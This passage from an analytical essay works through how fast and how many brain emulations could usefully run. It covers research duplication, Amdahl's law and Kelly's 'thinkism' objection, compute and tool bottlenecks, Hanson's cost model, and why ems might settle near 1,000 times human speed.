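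Copies of one person would find it easier to understand each other than strangers would. They would start with the same vocabulary, habits and knowledge, so one copy could leave out most of what it would have to explain to a stranger. But a copy wouldn't know what another copy decided yesterday, and the longer they worked apart, the more they would have to explain.

### Duplicated research

Researchers also lose effort when several of them unknowingly work on the same idea. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and usually assume that n times as many researchers produce n^λ times as much progress, where λ is less than one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a λ of 0.75 as a conservative estimate. At that value, 100 times as much research effort in a year would have the same effect as making research only about 30 times faster.

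The evidence for any exact value of λ is weak. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) concluded that the data in an influential study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues don't support the value the study assumes. Part of the apparent duplication may come from later recruits being less able, because the most talented people tend to go into research first. Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the effect to this. A thousand copies of one person would all be equally able, so they might lose less productivity than a thousand human recruits would.

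Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, separate the speed of workers from their number. They imagine an AI company whose 4,000 researchers are replaced by 200,000 automated ones, each 50 times faster than a person. They count the higher speed in full, but assume that having 50 times as many workers only about triples output (an exponent, λ, of 0.3). For a smaller company growing from 800 to 4,000 researchers, they use 0.7. They also suggest that a person gets more done in one year than in 50 separate weeks, because starting and switching tasks takes time. One mind working for a long stretch would therefore achieve more than many minds splitting the same number of hours.

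The table extends each estimate to 1,000 copies, which takes some of them well beyond the cases they were meant for.

| Basis | λ | Output of 1,000 copies (one copy = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Work that divides perfectly | 1 | 1,000 |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research in general | 0.75 | 178 |
| Greenblatt and Lifland, 800 to 4,000 researchers | 0.7 | 126 |
| Gote and colleagues, open-source software | 0.49–0.64 | 29–84 |
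| Greenblatt and Lifland, 4,000 to 200,000 researchers | 0.3 | 8 |

An emulation at S = 1,000 that kept all its skills and memories would produce 1,000 on this scale.

### What copies add

Copies can make independent attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. The copies need something to make them differ, such as random noise or different instructions. Otherwise they would all have the same thoughts, and the chance of success would stay at 1%.

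A fast mind can also try 1,000 times and learn from each failure, but it may carry a mistaken assumption from one attempt to the next. The operator can make the attempts independent by saving the emulation's state at the beginning and restarting from there each time. The attempts take no longer in sequence than they would with 1,000 copies working side by side, and only one copy has to run at a time.

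Neither method removes the person's own blind spots. Suppose that everyone in a group estimates the cost of a bridge, that each estimate has an error with variance σ², and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n estimates is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, this approaches ρσ², not zero. If copies of one engineer have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging 1,000 of them shrinks the typical error by only 29%. Averaging ten different engineers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 would shrink it by 56%. These correlations are made up, but they show why a few different people can be more useful than many copies. Greenblatt and Lifland raise the same problem for automated researchers. Even if each matched the best human, a group of them might do worse than a group of humans because they think too much alike. Their estimate assumes that somebody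 has solved this problem.

Copies can also specialise. Suppose a publisher wants a book in 256 languages, and an emulation takes two years to learn each one. At ordinary speed, 256 copies could learn one language each and finish in two years. One emulation at S = 1,000 could learn them all in 187 days, but it would have lived through 512 subjective years and might have forgotten the first hundred languages. Hanson makes a similar point about jobs that need coordination. Giving two tasks to one fast emulation avoids the need for two workers to communicate, but the emulation will probably be less suited to one of the tasks and will lose time switching.

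### Hanson's fast boss

Hanson applied these ideas to management in a talk on the economics of emulations. He described a firm with 256 workers in 64 teams of four, each with its own line boss. If every manager above the line bosses oversees four people, the firm also needs 16 middle managers, four vice-presidents and a chief executive, or 21 people. Hanson replaced those 21 with one boss who runs about 21 times faster than the workers and so has as much time as the 21 managers combined.

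The firm does as much managing as before, but one mind now does all of it above the team level. Bad news no longer has to pass through two intermediate managers to reach the top. If two teams make conflicting plans, the boss has heard both and may notice the conflict, whereas in the old firm the only person above both teams might have been the chief executive.

A human couldn't manage 64 line bosses properly. Fortune (2026) gives 25 people per manager as the usual outer limit, in an article about a Meta division with 50. A manager with 25 people has about 19 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. The fast boss has 168 subjective hours in that time, or more than two and a half hours for each line boss. Hanson suggests that line bosses would run at the boss's speed during meetings, so a meeting of that length would take seven and a half minutes of clock time.

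Rest and memory are harder problems for the boss. Human managers rest while the firm is closed, but a boss sped up 21 times lives through a whole week during an eight-hour working day and has to sleep during that time. If the boss works eight hours in every subjective 24, matching 21 managers during office hours takes a speedup of 63. Hanson answers that ems could sleep and relax at an even higher speed. The boss would also live through at least 21 subjective working days between daily meetings with a team, so yesterday's discussion would be about a month old for the boss. A 40-year career would take less than two calendar years.

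Critics of the example asked why only the boss should be fast. If a speedup of 21 is possible, the firm could instead have 16 workers, four line bosses and a chief executive, all running at S = 16, and get the same amount of work done.

| Firm | Minds to store | Subjective hours per clock hour | Layers of managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at ordinary speed | 341 | 341 | 4 |
| One boss at S = 21 | 321 | 341 | 2 |
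| Everyone at S = 16 | 21 | 336 | 2 |

The all-fast firm has as few layers as Hanson's, stores a fifteenth as many minds, and finishes any chain of dependent steps 16 times faster. It also has fewer people to coordinate, which should make each of them more productive, judging by the evidence from software teams.

Hanson replied that faster ems have to be closer together to talk without noticeable delays, which means paying for expensive space near the people they work with. This hardly matters at S = 16. If a subjective round-trip delay of a tenth of a second is acceptable and signals travel at half the speed of light, two speakers can be about 470 kilometres apart at S = 16, but only about 7.5 kilometres apart at S = 1,000.

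Hanson's other reply is stronger. He argues that most tasks must be finished by a particular time, with little reward for finishing much sooner, and that workers must keep pace with whatever they coordinate with. An em that repairs pipes or talks to human customers gains little from running at S = 16, while a boss who mainly thinks and talks to other ems can use the extra speed. Someone else in the discussion defended the slow workers by supposing that the firm needs 256 different skills. So Hanson's arrangement suits a firm whose workers deal with the outside world or have very different skills, but the critics seem to be right about a firm that writes software. The price of speed and memory could change either answer.

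### One project under five arrangements

Suppose an operator wants a new operating system, which takes 100 subjective years of design and programming. Ten of those years are a chain of decisions that each depend on the one before. The other 90 can be divided among any number of copies. The hardware can run any combination of n copies at speed S for which n × S = 1,000, and testing takes no time. If one copy works through the chain and all n then share the rest, the clock time in years is

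(10 + 90/n^λ) / S

The table uses three values of λ: perfect division, the 0.75 from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and the range that follows from Gote and colleagues. The last column shows how much time each emulation would live through if λ is 0.75 and all of them run throughout.

| Arrangement | Perfect division | λ = 0.75 | Losses as in open-source teams | Subjective years per emulation |
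|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at S = 1,000 | 37 days | 37 days | 37 days | 100 |
| 4 at S = 250 | 47 days | 61 days | 69–82 days | 42 |
| 10 at S = 100 | 69 days | 95 days | 111–144 days | 26 |
| 100 at S = 10 | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.5–2 years | 13 |
| 1,000 at S = 1 | 10.1 years | 10.5 years | 11.1–13.1 years | 10.5 |

A thousand copies at ordinary speed take about 100 times as long as the single fast mind, almost entirely because of the ten-year chain. Dividing the other 90 years of work perfectly would save them only a few months to three years. If there were no chain and the work were divided perfectly, every arrangement would take 37 days.

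In the fastest arrangement, one person has to work for 100 subjective years and still remember the early decisions at the end. Four emulations at S = 250 would take at most 45 days longer, and if λ is 0.75, each would work for 42 years, about one long career. Ten at S = 100 would each work for 26 years and finish in two to five months. The ten could also be emulations of different people, so one might notice a mistake that every copy of another would miss.

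## Work that faster thinking cannot hurry

The operating-system example assumed that testing takes no time. Most real projects have to wait for things that run at ordinary speed, such as cell cultures, building crews and compilers. By Amdahl's law, those waits soon take up most of the schedule as thinking gets faster. The table shows a project that would take 1,000 days at S = 1.

| Share that is thinking | S = 10 | S = 1,000 | S = 1,000,000 | Largest possible gain |
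|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 days | 500.5 days | 500 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 190 days | 101 days | 100 days | 10 times |
| 99% | 109 days | 11 days | 10 days | 100 times |

If half of a 1,000-day project is thinking, a tenfold speedup (S = 10) saves 450 days. Raising S from 10 to 1,000 saves another 49.5 days, and raising it to 1,000,000 saves 12 hours more. A project reaches half its maximum pace when the thinking takes as long as the waiting, which happens at S = f/(1 − f), where f is the share of the project that is thinking. A project that is 99% thinking reaches this point at S = 99, and any further speedup would less than double its pace.

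### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called the neglect of these waits "thinkism" in an essay of that title, published on his blog, The Technium, in late 2008. Kelly attacks a scenario in which a new superhuman AI takes only hours to work out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins by email and has self-assembling machines a few days later. He predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

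Kelly found the mistake in an essay which claimed that even humans could probably solve the remaining difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. A fast emulation would have exactly that, since 300 subjective years take 110 days at S = 1,000. Kelly calls the belief that thinking is enough "thinkism" and says that it confuses intelligence with work. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows how cells age, and the existing scientific literature doesn't contain enough data to work it out.
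2. The missing data must come from experiments, because thinking about possible data doesn't produce the real data.
3. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because a cell's metabolism can't be hurried.
4. A faster mind would therefore have its thoughts sooner but would still wait for results.

Kelly argues that without a particle collider, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. Kelly accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, and denies only that the results would be instant.

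A later version, The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*, adds that solving problems takes experience, imagination and persistence, such as repeating an experiment until it works. This weakens the case against speed a little, because a faster emulation would have more subjective time to persist and to gain some kinds of experience.

### Learning more from existing data

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* challenges Kelly's first step. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After a month and a half, humanity has about four million bits, which form a single picture of another universe. The next picture comes ten years later, and in the meantime physicists work out that the first one shows objects in a five-dimensional space. To test their theories, they show new students only the first 32 rows of the picture and see how well the students' models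 predict the other 224. The senders are slow and not very bright. Humanity takes control of their world in three days of the senders' time, which is half a billion years for humans, a speedup of about 60 billion.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using the available data efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, at least as one hypothesis, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple.

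The students' exercise is a real way to test a theory without a new experiment, but the story's author decided how much the pictures would reveal. The computational physicist who writes as titotal concluded that the apple video doesn't contain the necessary information. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force several billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the wind. Each extra frame of the apple also adds less information than the one before, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing. The two pictures in titotal's article came from computer graphics projects whose code contained no theory of gravity, so nobody could have deduced one from them.

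An emulation would have far more to work with than three frames, because scientific journals are full of measurements from equipment like Cavendish's, and these may support useful conclusions that nobody has drawn yet. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet the first known flight was in 1783. Nobody knows how many such oversights remain. titotal agrees that an AI could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments, but holds that it would still have needed those experiments.

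### Faster and better-planned experiments

*Think Twice* also disputes the claim that experiments must take as long as they do now. It proposes running them faster, using less material, running many at once and choosing them better. Laboratories already do some of this. The paper describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

Planning experiments in advance and running them side by side can reduce the number of rounds, though each experiment still takes as long. Suppose a biologist needs ten rounds of cell experiments lasting two weeks each, and each round has two possible results that determine what to test next. One after another, the rounds take 20 weeks. The biologist could instead plan for every possible sequence of results and run all 1,023 experiments in the same two weeks. Few people would have the patience to design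 that many experiments when they need only ten of the answers. If the planning took five subjective years, an emulation at S = 1,000 could finish it in less than two days.

The trick fails if the planner didn't foresee a result, or if a round needs something the previous round produced, such as a second generation of mice. It also can't shorten the remaining two weeks.

Smaller apparatus can shorten some experiments. The time chemicals take to mix by diffusion is proportional to the square of the distance, so a drop a tenth as wide mixes 100 times faster. *Think Twice* imagines testing gravity with a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of weights dropped from a tower. But a cell doesn't divide sooner in a smaller dish, and Kelly relies most on the example of ageing.

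Simulation might avoid the wait. Kelly anticipated this reply and answered that people still have to test a simulated cell against real cells, at the real cells' pace. *Think Twice* accepts the need for testing but argues that it has to happen only once. After engineers had established the laws that govern bridges, they could design new bridges by calculation. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 essay, objects that most of the simulations a scientist would want are far too large to compute and may always be. Both sides can agree that simulation works for bridges, so the disagreement is mainly about biology. Simulations also take computer time, and one that runs for a day would keep an emulation at S = 1,000 waiting 2.7 subjective years.

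### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Economists describe this dispute with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If thinking C and physical work P are both 1 at the start, and thinking accounts for a share a of research spending, a common formula for research effort is

F = ((1 − a)P^r + aC^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

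At σ = 0.5, with P fixed at 1 and C equal to S, this becomes Amdahl's law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses σ = 1, which makes effort C^a × P^(1−a), and sets a at 0.7 because about 70% of American research and development spending goes on labour. That share is only a rough measure of thinking, since labour includes manual work. The table keeps a at 0.7 and shows how much research effort rises if only the thinking speeds up.

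| σ | Meaning | S = 10 | S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Extra thinking is useless without extra experiments | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Amdahl's law | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 | Formula in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 5 | 126 |
| 2.58 | Thinking replaces experiments easily | 6.6 | about 560 |

The choice of σ makes a moderate difference at S = 10, but at S = 1,000 it determines whether a fast mind transforms a field or barely affects it.

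In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied AI research, where the experiments are computer runs on expensive chips. They examined how four AI companies changed their use of computing and staff between 2014 and 2024 as relative prices changed. Their basic model gave σ = 2.58. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading AI systems, which makes a realistic experiment more expensive each year, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

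The same data therefore support both the top and bottom rows of the table. The data include only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the effect of scarce experiments to future research.

Greenblatt and Lifland imagine slowing researchers down, so that an AI company has only a week of working time to do a year's research but can still use a full year's worth of computing. Most people would expect it to achieve much less, even though it could run as many experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland see no reason why thinking time should matter below ordinary human speed and stop mattering just above it. They guess that a company with 50 times as many researchers, each 50 times faster, would make progress about 20 times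 as fast with the same computing. The argument rests on intuition, but it counts against σ = 0, at which extra thinking would add nothing.

### Slow tools

A fast emulation would also find its computer slow. Jacob Cannell, who proposed the artificial cortex described earlier, pointed out that at S = 1,000,000 a one-gigahertz computer seems to run at one kilohertz. Compiling even a simple program, or translating it into instructions the machine can carry out, would take a subjective year.

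For larger programs, *TAOS-CI* (2021) gives the time needed to build two machine-learning packages, Caffe and TensorFlow. Most of it goes on compiling.

| Job | Clock time | Subjective wait at S = 10 | At S = 1,000 | At S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell's simple program | about 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 hours | about a year |
| Caffe | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | a week | 19 years |
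| TensorFlow | 51 minutes | 8.5 hours | 5 weeks | 97 years |

*The Cost of Downgrading Build Systems* (2025) cites research finding that programmers think a build should take at most ten minutes for them to stay productive. For an emulation to wait no more than ten subjective minutes, the build would have to finish in 0.6 seconds at S = 1,000 and in 0.6 milliseconds at S = 1,000,000.

The virtual world around the emulation needs fast computers too. At S = 1,000,000, a display with 60 frames per subjective second would have to render 60 million frames per clock second. Cannell therefore imagines the mind in a dark room with a text terminal.

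These conditions would hinder mathematics, writing and design on paper the least. A person who types five characters per subjective second would type five million per clock second, which leaves a one-gigahertz processor 200 ticks for each character, enough to store it but not to run a modern word processor. A gigabit internet connection would deliver one kilobit per subjective second, so a book of a million characters would take a little over two subjective hours to arrive. Cannell suggests that the mind could study any subject that people have written about and produce a book every subjective year, which is about 30 seconds of clock time.

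AI coding agents already show how slow tools limit a fast worker. A language model decides what to do, waits while a tool such as a compiler or test program runs, and then reads the result. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 coding-agent sessions by 43 developers. Between a developer's request and the agent's final answer, tools took 60% of the time and the model about 41%, with a slight overlap. Even an infinitely fast model would therefore have made this process only about 1.7 times faster. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they took 85% of the time spent on tools. Over whole sessions, including the hours when developers were away, the agents spent 92% of the time waiting for the developer's next message.

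### Buying more machines

Extra machines can divide a job, for example by each compiling different files of the same program, although some steps still have to run in order. They can also work on different jobs, so the emulation always has something else to do.

Suppose an emulation at S = 1,000 thinks for one subjective hour before each build, and a build takes ten minutes of clock time. To stay busy, the emulation needs about 167 machines and as many independent tasks. It gets each result a subjective week after it last thought about that task, so it needs good notes. At S = 1,000,000, it would need about 167,000 machines and would wait 19 subjective years for each result. If each task depended on the one before, the extra machines would not help.

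*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a faster model speeds up coding agents with different numbers of processor cores for their tools. When several requests ran at once, a model that responded three times faster made the whole job 1.5 times faster with two cores and 2.6 times faster with eight. Extra cores also helped most when the model was fast. They made almost no difference to web searches, which spent most of their time waiting for the model and for remote servers.

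### How much of a job is thinking

Surveys of working time give a rough idea of how much of a job would speed up. The 484 Microsoft software developers surveyed in *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) spent about 11% of their week writing new code, 9% debugging, 6% designing systems and 5% reviewing code, compared with 12% on meetings and other communication. In *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022), professors at large American universities expected to spend 38% of their working hours on research, 15% on raising money, for example by writing grant applications, and the rest on teaching, administration and other duties.

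The table ranks these jobs by the share of each one that is mostly thinking. The first and last rows are judgements because no measurements are available.

| Work | Share that is mostly thinking | Largest gain if only that share speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, writing and design on paper | Nearly all | Very large |
| Professors' research and fundraising | 53% | 2.1 times |
| Coding agents' own output | 41% | 1.7 times |
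| Microsoft developers' coding, debugging, design and code review | 31% | 1.4 times |
| Studies of ageing in animals | Very little | Close to none |

The gains depend heavily on who else is fast, because meetings hold up a fast developer only if the colleagues run at ordinary speed. If the Microsoft developers' colleagues were all fast too, the 12% of the week spent on meetings and other communication would also speed up, and the largest possible gain would rise from 1.4 times to 1.8 times. An emulation could also leave meetings and teaching to someone else. But many professors' research hours include laboratory work that wouldn't speed up at all.

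### When discoveries get harder

Research can also slow down because people make the easiest discoveries first. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson answers people who expect fast emulations to overcome this by sheer effort. They imagine replacing a field's 1,000 average researchers with a million emulations of top researchers, each 100 times as productive and running at S = 1,000,000. The emulations would do 100 billion times as much research, so three centuries of progress would take a tenth of a second.

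Hanson replies that these emulations would cost at least as much to run as a trillion at ordinary speed. He also doubts that copies of a star researcher would be 100 times as productive in a new field, because part of a star's record is luck. His main objection is that progress doesn't rise in proportion to effort. Where people have measured it, he says, progress seems to rise more nearly with the square root of the number of researchers. If progress were proportional to effort, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster, and he sees little sign of that.

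Taking the square root doesn't refute the claim. The square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, and at that rate three centuries of progress would take about eight hours. The square root also may not apply to speed, because the measurements compare larger and smaller numbers of researchers, who partly duplicate one another's work. If all the researchers in a field and everything they depend on ran S times faster, they would make every discovery S times sooner, however hard it was.

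Rising difficulty reduces the value of extra research. Suppose the first doubling of a technology's performance takes one year of work, and each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In one calendar year, researchers at ordinary speed achieve one doubling. At S = 1,000 they achieve about ten, and at S = 1,000,000 about 20.

Hanson's stronger point is that a research field depends on much outside it. He argues that most useful innovation doesn't come from formal research, and that advances in one field often rely on advances in others. Einstein, for instance, built general relativity on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had invented earlier for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes only about 10% of productivity growth to private research and development, and 50% to giving workers more equipment and other capital. These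 figures describe today's amount of research and don't limit what much faster research could add. But a fast field that needs practical experience from factories and customers will have to wait for it.

Hanson's blog post also predicted that AI built without copying brains would need two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical area, and one reader commented that it had aged badly. The argument about research effort doesn't depend on that forecast. Hanson also doesn't think physical limits would stop most fields. Where research depends only moderately on physical processes, he expects people to spend more on the rest of the work and lose only a little speed.

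## What speed costs and which speeds emulations would choose

A faster emulation often finishes a project only slightly sooner, so its operator must decide how much speed is worth paying for. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy run by emulations, which he calls ems, and expects most of them to run about 1,000 times faster than a human brain. His estimate depends on what speed costs and what ems would use it for.

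### The cost model

Running an emulation takes memory to hold the state of the brain and computing to update it. Suppose that memory costs m dollars per hour of clock time, and that computing costs c dollars per hour at S = 1. The total cost per clock hour is

m + cS

and the cost per subjective hour is

m/S + c

Memory costs the same at every speed, because a fast emulation has as many synapses to store as a slow one. Computing costs rise in proportion to speed, because so much of the brain's work is parallel. To double the speed, the operator can buy twice as many equally fast circuits and have each one simulate half as many neurons.

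Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed the "top cheap" speed. *Scales* argues from the circuit speeds described earlier that this is at least a million times real time, but allows that expensive energy and cooling could lower it. Above the top cheap speed, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost. Hanson expects this premium to grow without limit as the speed approaches a maximum, which might be a billion times real time.

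Hanson assumes that operators speed up an emulation by adding chips at the same clock rate, so his model fails only when adding chips no longer increases speed. One critic objected that processors waste more energy the faster they run, so a thousandfold speedup should cost far more than 1,000 times as much. That is true if the operator instead raises the clock rate of the same chip.

At any speed between the two extremes, a subjective hour of thought costs about c dollars. A report that takes 100 subjective hours therefore costs about the same whether the emulation writes it in four days or six minutes.

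### The slow end

Slowing an emulation down saves little money once memory makes up most of the cost. Hanson calls the speed at which memory and computing cost the same (m/c in the formula) the "base" speed. Far above the base speed, halving an emulation's speed cuts its cost per clock hour almost in half. Halving the speed saves 25% at the base speed and less than 5% at a tenth of it.

To find the base speed, Hanson asked the research group AI Impacts how much the brain stores and computes. Using those estimates and current hardware prices, *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace 2015) reports a base speed between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁶ of human speed. The middle estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, at which one subjective second takes 317 years. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson adds that the relative cost of storage and computing has apparently changed little in four decades, which gives some reason to apply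 the same ratio to future hardware.

Running slowly would make retirement cheap. Suppose an em has saved a tenth of what a year at S = 1 costs, and earns 1% interest a year. The interest would pay for running at a thousandth of human speed indefinitely, or one subjective week every 19 years. Hanson compares such retirees to ghosts, because they respond slowly, have little influence and are easy to ignore. They are also closer to death in subjective time, since a war or an economic collapse would come after fewer subjective days. At 10⁻¹⁰ of human speed, a 1,000-year civilization would last about three subjective seconds.

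### The bill on today's chips

The 2026 estimate of 20,000 H100s for one emulation implies a very different base speed. At $2 per chip per hour, those chips cost $40,000 per clock hour, within a range of $20,000 to $80,000. The operator needs that many chips to hold the synapses, however slowly the emulation runs, so extra speed is free until the processors are fully busy. A subjective hour costs $40,000 at S = 1 and $8,000 at S = 5, which is the highest speed possible with this many chips according to the estimate.

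The slower speeds calculated earlier, which allow for memory traffic, leave less room for savings. The table combines them with the same rental price.

| Chips | Cost per clock hour | Speedup | Cost per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $40,000 | 1–2.3 | $17,000–40,000 |
| 200,000 | $400,000 | 9–19 | $21,000–44,000 |
| 2,000,000 | $4 million | 50–71 | $56,000–80,000 |

Here the cost per subjective hour stays roughly level from about S = 1 to S = 20 and then climbs. Hanson describes the same pattern, but with the cost level over a much wider range, from about 10⁻¹⁰ to a million times human speed.

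The upper limits differ because network latency limits the speed of the H100s, whereas Hanson assumes machines built specially for running brains. The lower limits differ because an H100 comes with fast, expensive memory attached. Hanson treats storage and computing as separate purchases, so a slow em can keep its brain in cheap storage and buy very little computing.

An operator could get closer to Hanson's lower limit by having emulations share chips. Each emulation would run for an hour, and then its state would be stored on disk while others ran. At a cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing a two-petabyte state costs about $55 an hour, or 1/730 of the cost of running the emulation. The base speed would then be about 1/730 of human speed, ignoring the time spent copying. Grace's middle estimate is still more than ten million times lower, so it must be based on much cheaper storage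 relative to computing.

Energy would be a larger share of computing costs in Hanson's economy than it is now. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, powering the 20,000 chips, which draw 14 megawatts, costs $1,400 an hour, less than 4% of the rent. Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting their hardware.

### Reasons to run fast

If an hour of thought costs the same at S = 10 as at S = 1,000, the choice of speed depends on its purpose. Competition is one reason to run fast. Hanson expects an economy of ems to double every few weeks, so a program that takes five years to write at human speed would be obsolete long before it was finished, unless a fast em wrote it. Firms would also use fast ems to finish ahead of rivals.

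The useful speed for an em that controls a machine depends on how quickly the machine can move. A person's limbs swing back and forth in a fraction of a second, and human reaction times are about as short. Reacting much faster would help only occasionally, because the limbs couldn't carry out the decision any sooner. An em that operates a smaller, quicker machine would benefit from a faster brain.

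Speed can also shorten a worker's time away from work. Hanson suggests that ems might work 12 hours in each subjective day. An em that works at S = 1 and spends the other 12 hours resting and sleeping at S = 1,000 is away for 43 seconds. The rest uses the same amount of computing as it would at ordinary speed, so it costs no more. However, the em needs a faster machine for those 43 seconds. Hanson suggests that hardware could run hot for a short time if it can absorb enough heat, or that the em could move to other hardware, although switching also has a cost.

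In a negotiation, an em at S = 10 has ten times as long to prepare each reply as an opponent at S = 1. Hanson therefore expects ems to buy more speed for arguments with higher stakes, and expects leaders of organizations to run faster than their subordinates, as in the fast boss example. Much of this spending would cancel out, since neither side gains an advantage if both run ten times faster.

The engineer Keith Henson thinks a similar contest would push everyone to the highest possible speed. In *Upload/Download*, Henson (2024) argues that people find intelligence attractive, and that one way to seem intelligent is to think faster than the person you want to impress. Everyone would then have to keep buying speed to stay ahead of the others. Hanson disagrees, and expects ems to show off with clever speech more than with fast speech, because anyone with money could buy speed.

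### Bodies that keep up with their brains

At S = 1,000, a half-second step in a human-sized body would last more than eight subjective minutes. An em would need a smaller body to walk at a natural pace, because small limbs move faster.

Suppose every length in a body is divided by S. Its muscles pull with a force proportional to their cross-section, which is S² times smaller, but they have S³ times less mass to move. Its limbs therefore accelerate S times faster, and they have only 1/S as far to go. The time for a movement is proportional to the square root of distance divided by acceleration, so it falls by a factor of S. An em running at 1,000 times human speed therefore needs a body about 1.7 millimetres tall for its limbs to feel as fast as usual.

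Such a body would take 19 milliseconds to fall its own height, which would feel like 19 seconds, so gravity would seem very weak. Wind would seem much stronger.

Real animals don't follow this rule. From bacteria to large vertebrates, top speed is roughly proportional to body length, so small and large animals take about the same time to travel their own length. The millimetre em would cover about 800 body lengths per second at an ordinary walking pace. Engineers would have to build bodies that move far faster than typical animals of the same size.

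Before the book, Hanson (1994) had worked out in *IF UPLOADS COME FIRST* that a body seven millimetres tall could hold a brain running at 260 times human speed on 16 watts. The brain would be a nanomechanical computer, a machine with molecule-sized moving parts that nobody has built. Hanson remarked that such people would glow like Tinkerbell in air and might live underwater to keep cool. If one of them lost heat only by radiation, its surface would reach roughly 1,500 °C. Hanson thought that billions could live in one high-rise with enough power and cooling, but even one billion would need 16 gigawatts.

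The calculation also assumed that a brain's state fits in 10¹⁵ bits, a sixteenth of the two petabytes in the 2026 estimate. But the brain could be outside the body, controlling it by radio from a nearby building, or the em could live in a virtual world without a physical body.

Body size therefore links an em's speed to the size of the things it handles, but it doesn't favour any particular speed. An em at S = 10 would be comfortable in a body 17 centimetres tall. Ems that never handle physical objects could ignore the rule.

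### How far apart ems can talk

Two ems can talk naturally if a reply reaches them before they notice a delay. If they run at speed S, accept a subjective round-trip delay of R seconds, and send signals at v kilometres per second, they can be at most

vR / (2S)

kilometres apart. The 2 is there because the signal has to travel both ways. With R = 0.1 seconds, about as fast as people react, and signals at the full speed of light, the limit at S = 1,000 is 15 kilometres. This matches the figure that Hanson gives. It is twice the distance calculated for the fast boss, where signals travelled at half the speed of light. At S = 1,000,000, the limit is 15 metres.

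Henson accepts a delay of two subjective seconds, as on a poor telephone line, and so gets 300 metres at S = 1,000,000. He imagines a hollow sphere 300 metres across, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling and covered with computers the size of coffee cups. It would house 28 million people and draw more than 500 gigawatts. At ten times the speed, the sphere would have to be a tenth as wide, with a hundredth of the surface:

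| Speedup (S) | Largest community on Henson's assumptions |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 28 million |
| 10,000,000 | 280,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,800 |

So even if everyone wanted to be as fast as possible, they would pay for speed by having fewer people to talk to.

### Why about 1,000

Hanson expects most ems to live in a few large, dense cities. He says ems slower than about S = 1,000 can talk to anyone in their city through virtual reality without moving their brains. Faster ems would have to move closer together or put up with delays, which is a reason not to run much faster than that.

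A fast-growing economy gives ems a reason not to run much slower. If ems ran below S = 1,000, their jobs would change before their careers ended, and some of what they had learned would be out of date. The table shows this effect for a 50-year career in an economy that doubles every three weeks, along with the matching body size and talking distance.

| Speedup (S) | Body height | Farthest natural conversation | Clock time for a 50-year career | Times the economy doubles |
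|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 cm | 1,500 km | 5 years | 87 |
| 100 | 17 mm | 150 km | 6 months | 9 |
| 250 | 7 mm | 60 km | 10 weeks | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 mm | 15 km | 18 days | 0.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.4 mm | 3.8 km | 4.6 days | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 mm | 15 m | 26 minutes | Almost none |

At S = 1,000, an em can complete a career in the time the economy takes to double, and can still hold a conversation with someone 15 kilometres away. *Variations*, another chapter of Hanson's book, puts the typical speed between 250 and 4,000.

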